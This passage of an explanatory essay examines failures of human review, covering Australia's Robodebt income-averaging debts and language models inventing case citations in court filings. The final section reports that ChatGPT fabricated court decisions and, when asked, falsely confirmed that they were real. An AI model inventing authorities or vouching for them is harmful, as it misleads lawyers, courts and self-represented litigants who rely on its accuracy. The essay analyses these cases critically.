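Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other half. The student's annual income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The student truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but now appears to have concealed $1,000 in each of those fortnights. In The Conversation, an expert who wrote a report for the official inquiry explains that averaging works only for people with stable earnings. Students are especially likely to get a false result because the tax year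 and the academic year do not coincide.

Staff used to investigate such mismatches before raising a debt, often by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of this work and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that people often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand these records itself.

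The scheme could have been accurate only if nearly everyone with a false debt disproved it, which seems unlikely from the totals. The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP. If both sets of figures cover the same debts, most of the people accused paid something, and the government collected about 43% of the money.

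Corrections therefore stopped at most 57% of the money from changing hands. The true share was probably well below that, because some people had not paid yet. Even people who successfully challenged a debt had first received a frightening letter and had to search for old payslips. The Royal Commission that held the inquiry concluded that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

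The reviewers in Tempe and in Australia failed for opposite reasons. Uber's operator could see the road clearly but had little reason to expect a mistake, whereas Robodebt's recipients had a strong reason to find the mistake but often lacked the records to prove it. Better incentives or a warning chime might have helped the operator, but they would not have given recipients the records they lacked, such as payslips from 2011.

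The department might have limited the damage by setting a higher threshold and using averaging only for people with steady wages all year, but the scheme would still have been unlawful. The law required the department to use what a person had actually earned in each fortnight, and the inquiry found that averaging "neither produced accurate results nor complied" with the law (Robodebt Royal Commission, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

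It would have been better to treat a mismatch as a reason to look at the file, and to have staff obtain the pay records before anyone mentioned a debt. Waiting a few more weeks would have done little harm, because the scheme pursued overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024).

The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019. It has since created thousands of permanent public-service jobs to restore human contact, according to AAP. The Michigan figures suggest that new staff will catch such errors only if they can see the pay records and have the authority to reject the method. Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote in the preface to the inquiry's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that there had been remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal.

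### Invented citations in court filings

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names, dates and quotations. The companies that sell these models warn users to check the output, and courts hold lawyers responsible for whatever they file. The companies and the courts therefore both assume that the user will catch nearly every invented case.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and another signed the resulting brief without checking it. The brief cited decisions that did not exist. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were, but a system that invents a case is unreliable for checking whether that case exists. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

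Later penalties have been larger. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two law firms had to pay about $31,000. The retired judge supervising the dispute wrote that the invented authorities nearly persuaded him and that he discovered the problem only when he looked them up. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court declined to award the opposing lawyers any money because they had not noticed the fabrications either.

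The *Noland* case suggests that opposing lawyers can't be relied on to catch faults in a brief, even though they have a strong incentive to look for them. They may assume that the citations are real because lawyers' citations almost always have been.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material. By November 2025 it had more than 500 cases, many involving people who represented themselves. The database can't show how often users catch invented material, because it leaves out errors that users deleted before filing and errors that nobody noticed.

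Failing to check citations is hard to defend on cost. If looking up a case takes two minutes and a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, each check costs $10. If an invented citation causes an average loss of $5,000, checking is worthwhile whenever more than one citation in 500 is invented.

Software can do part of this review more reliably than a tired lawyer. A program can look up each citation in a legal database, withhold any it can't find, and compare quotations with the text of the decision. Comparing quotations matters because a fabricated quotation can be attributed to a real case. Neither check shows whether the decision supports the argument, so someone still has to read the decision.

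The confidence threshold for providing a citation should be high even for people without a lawyer. They have no one to review the citation and perhaps no one to find a better case, but leaving out a doubtful citation usually weakens a brief much less than including an invented one.
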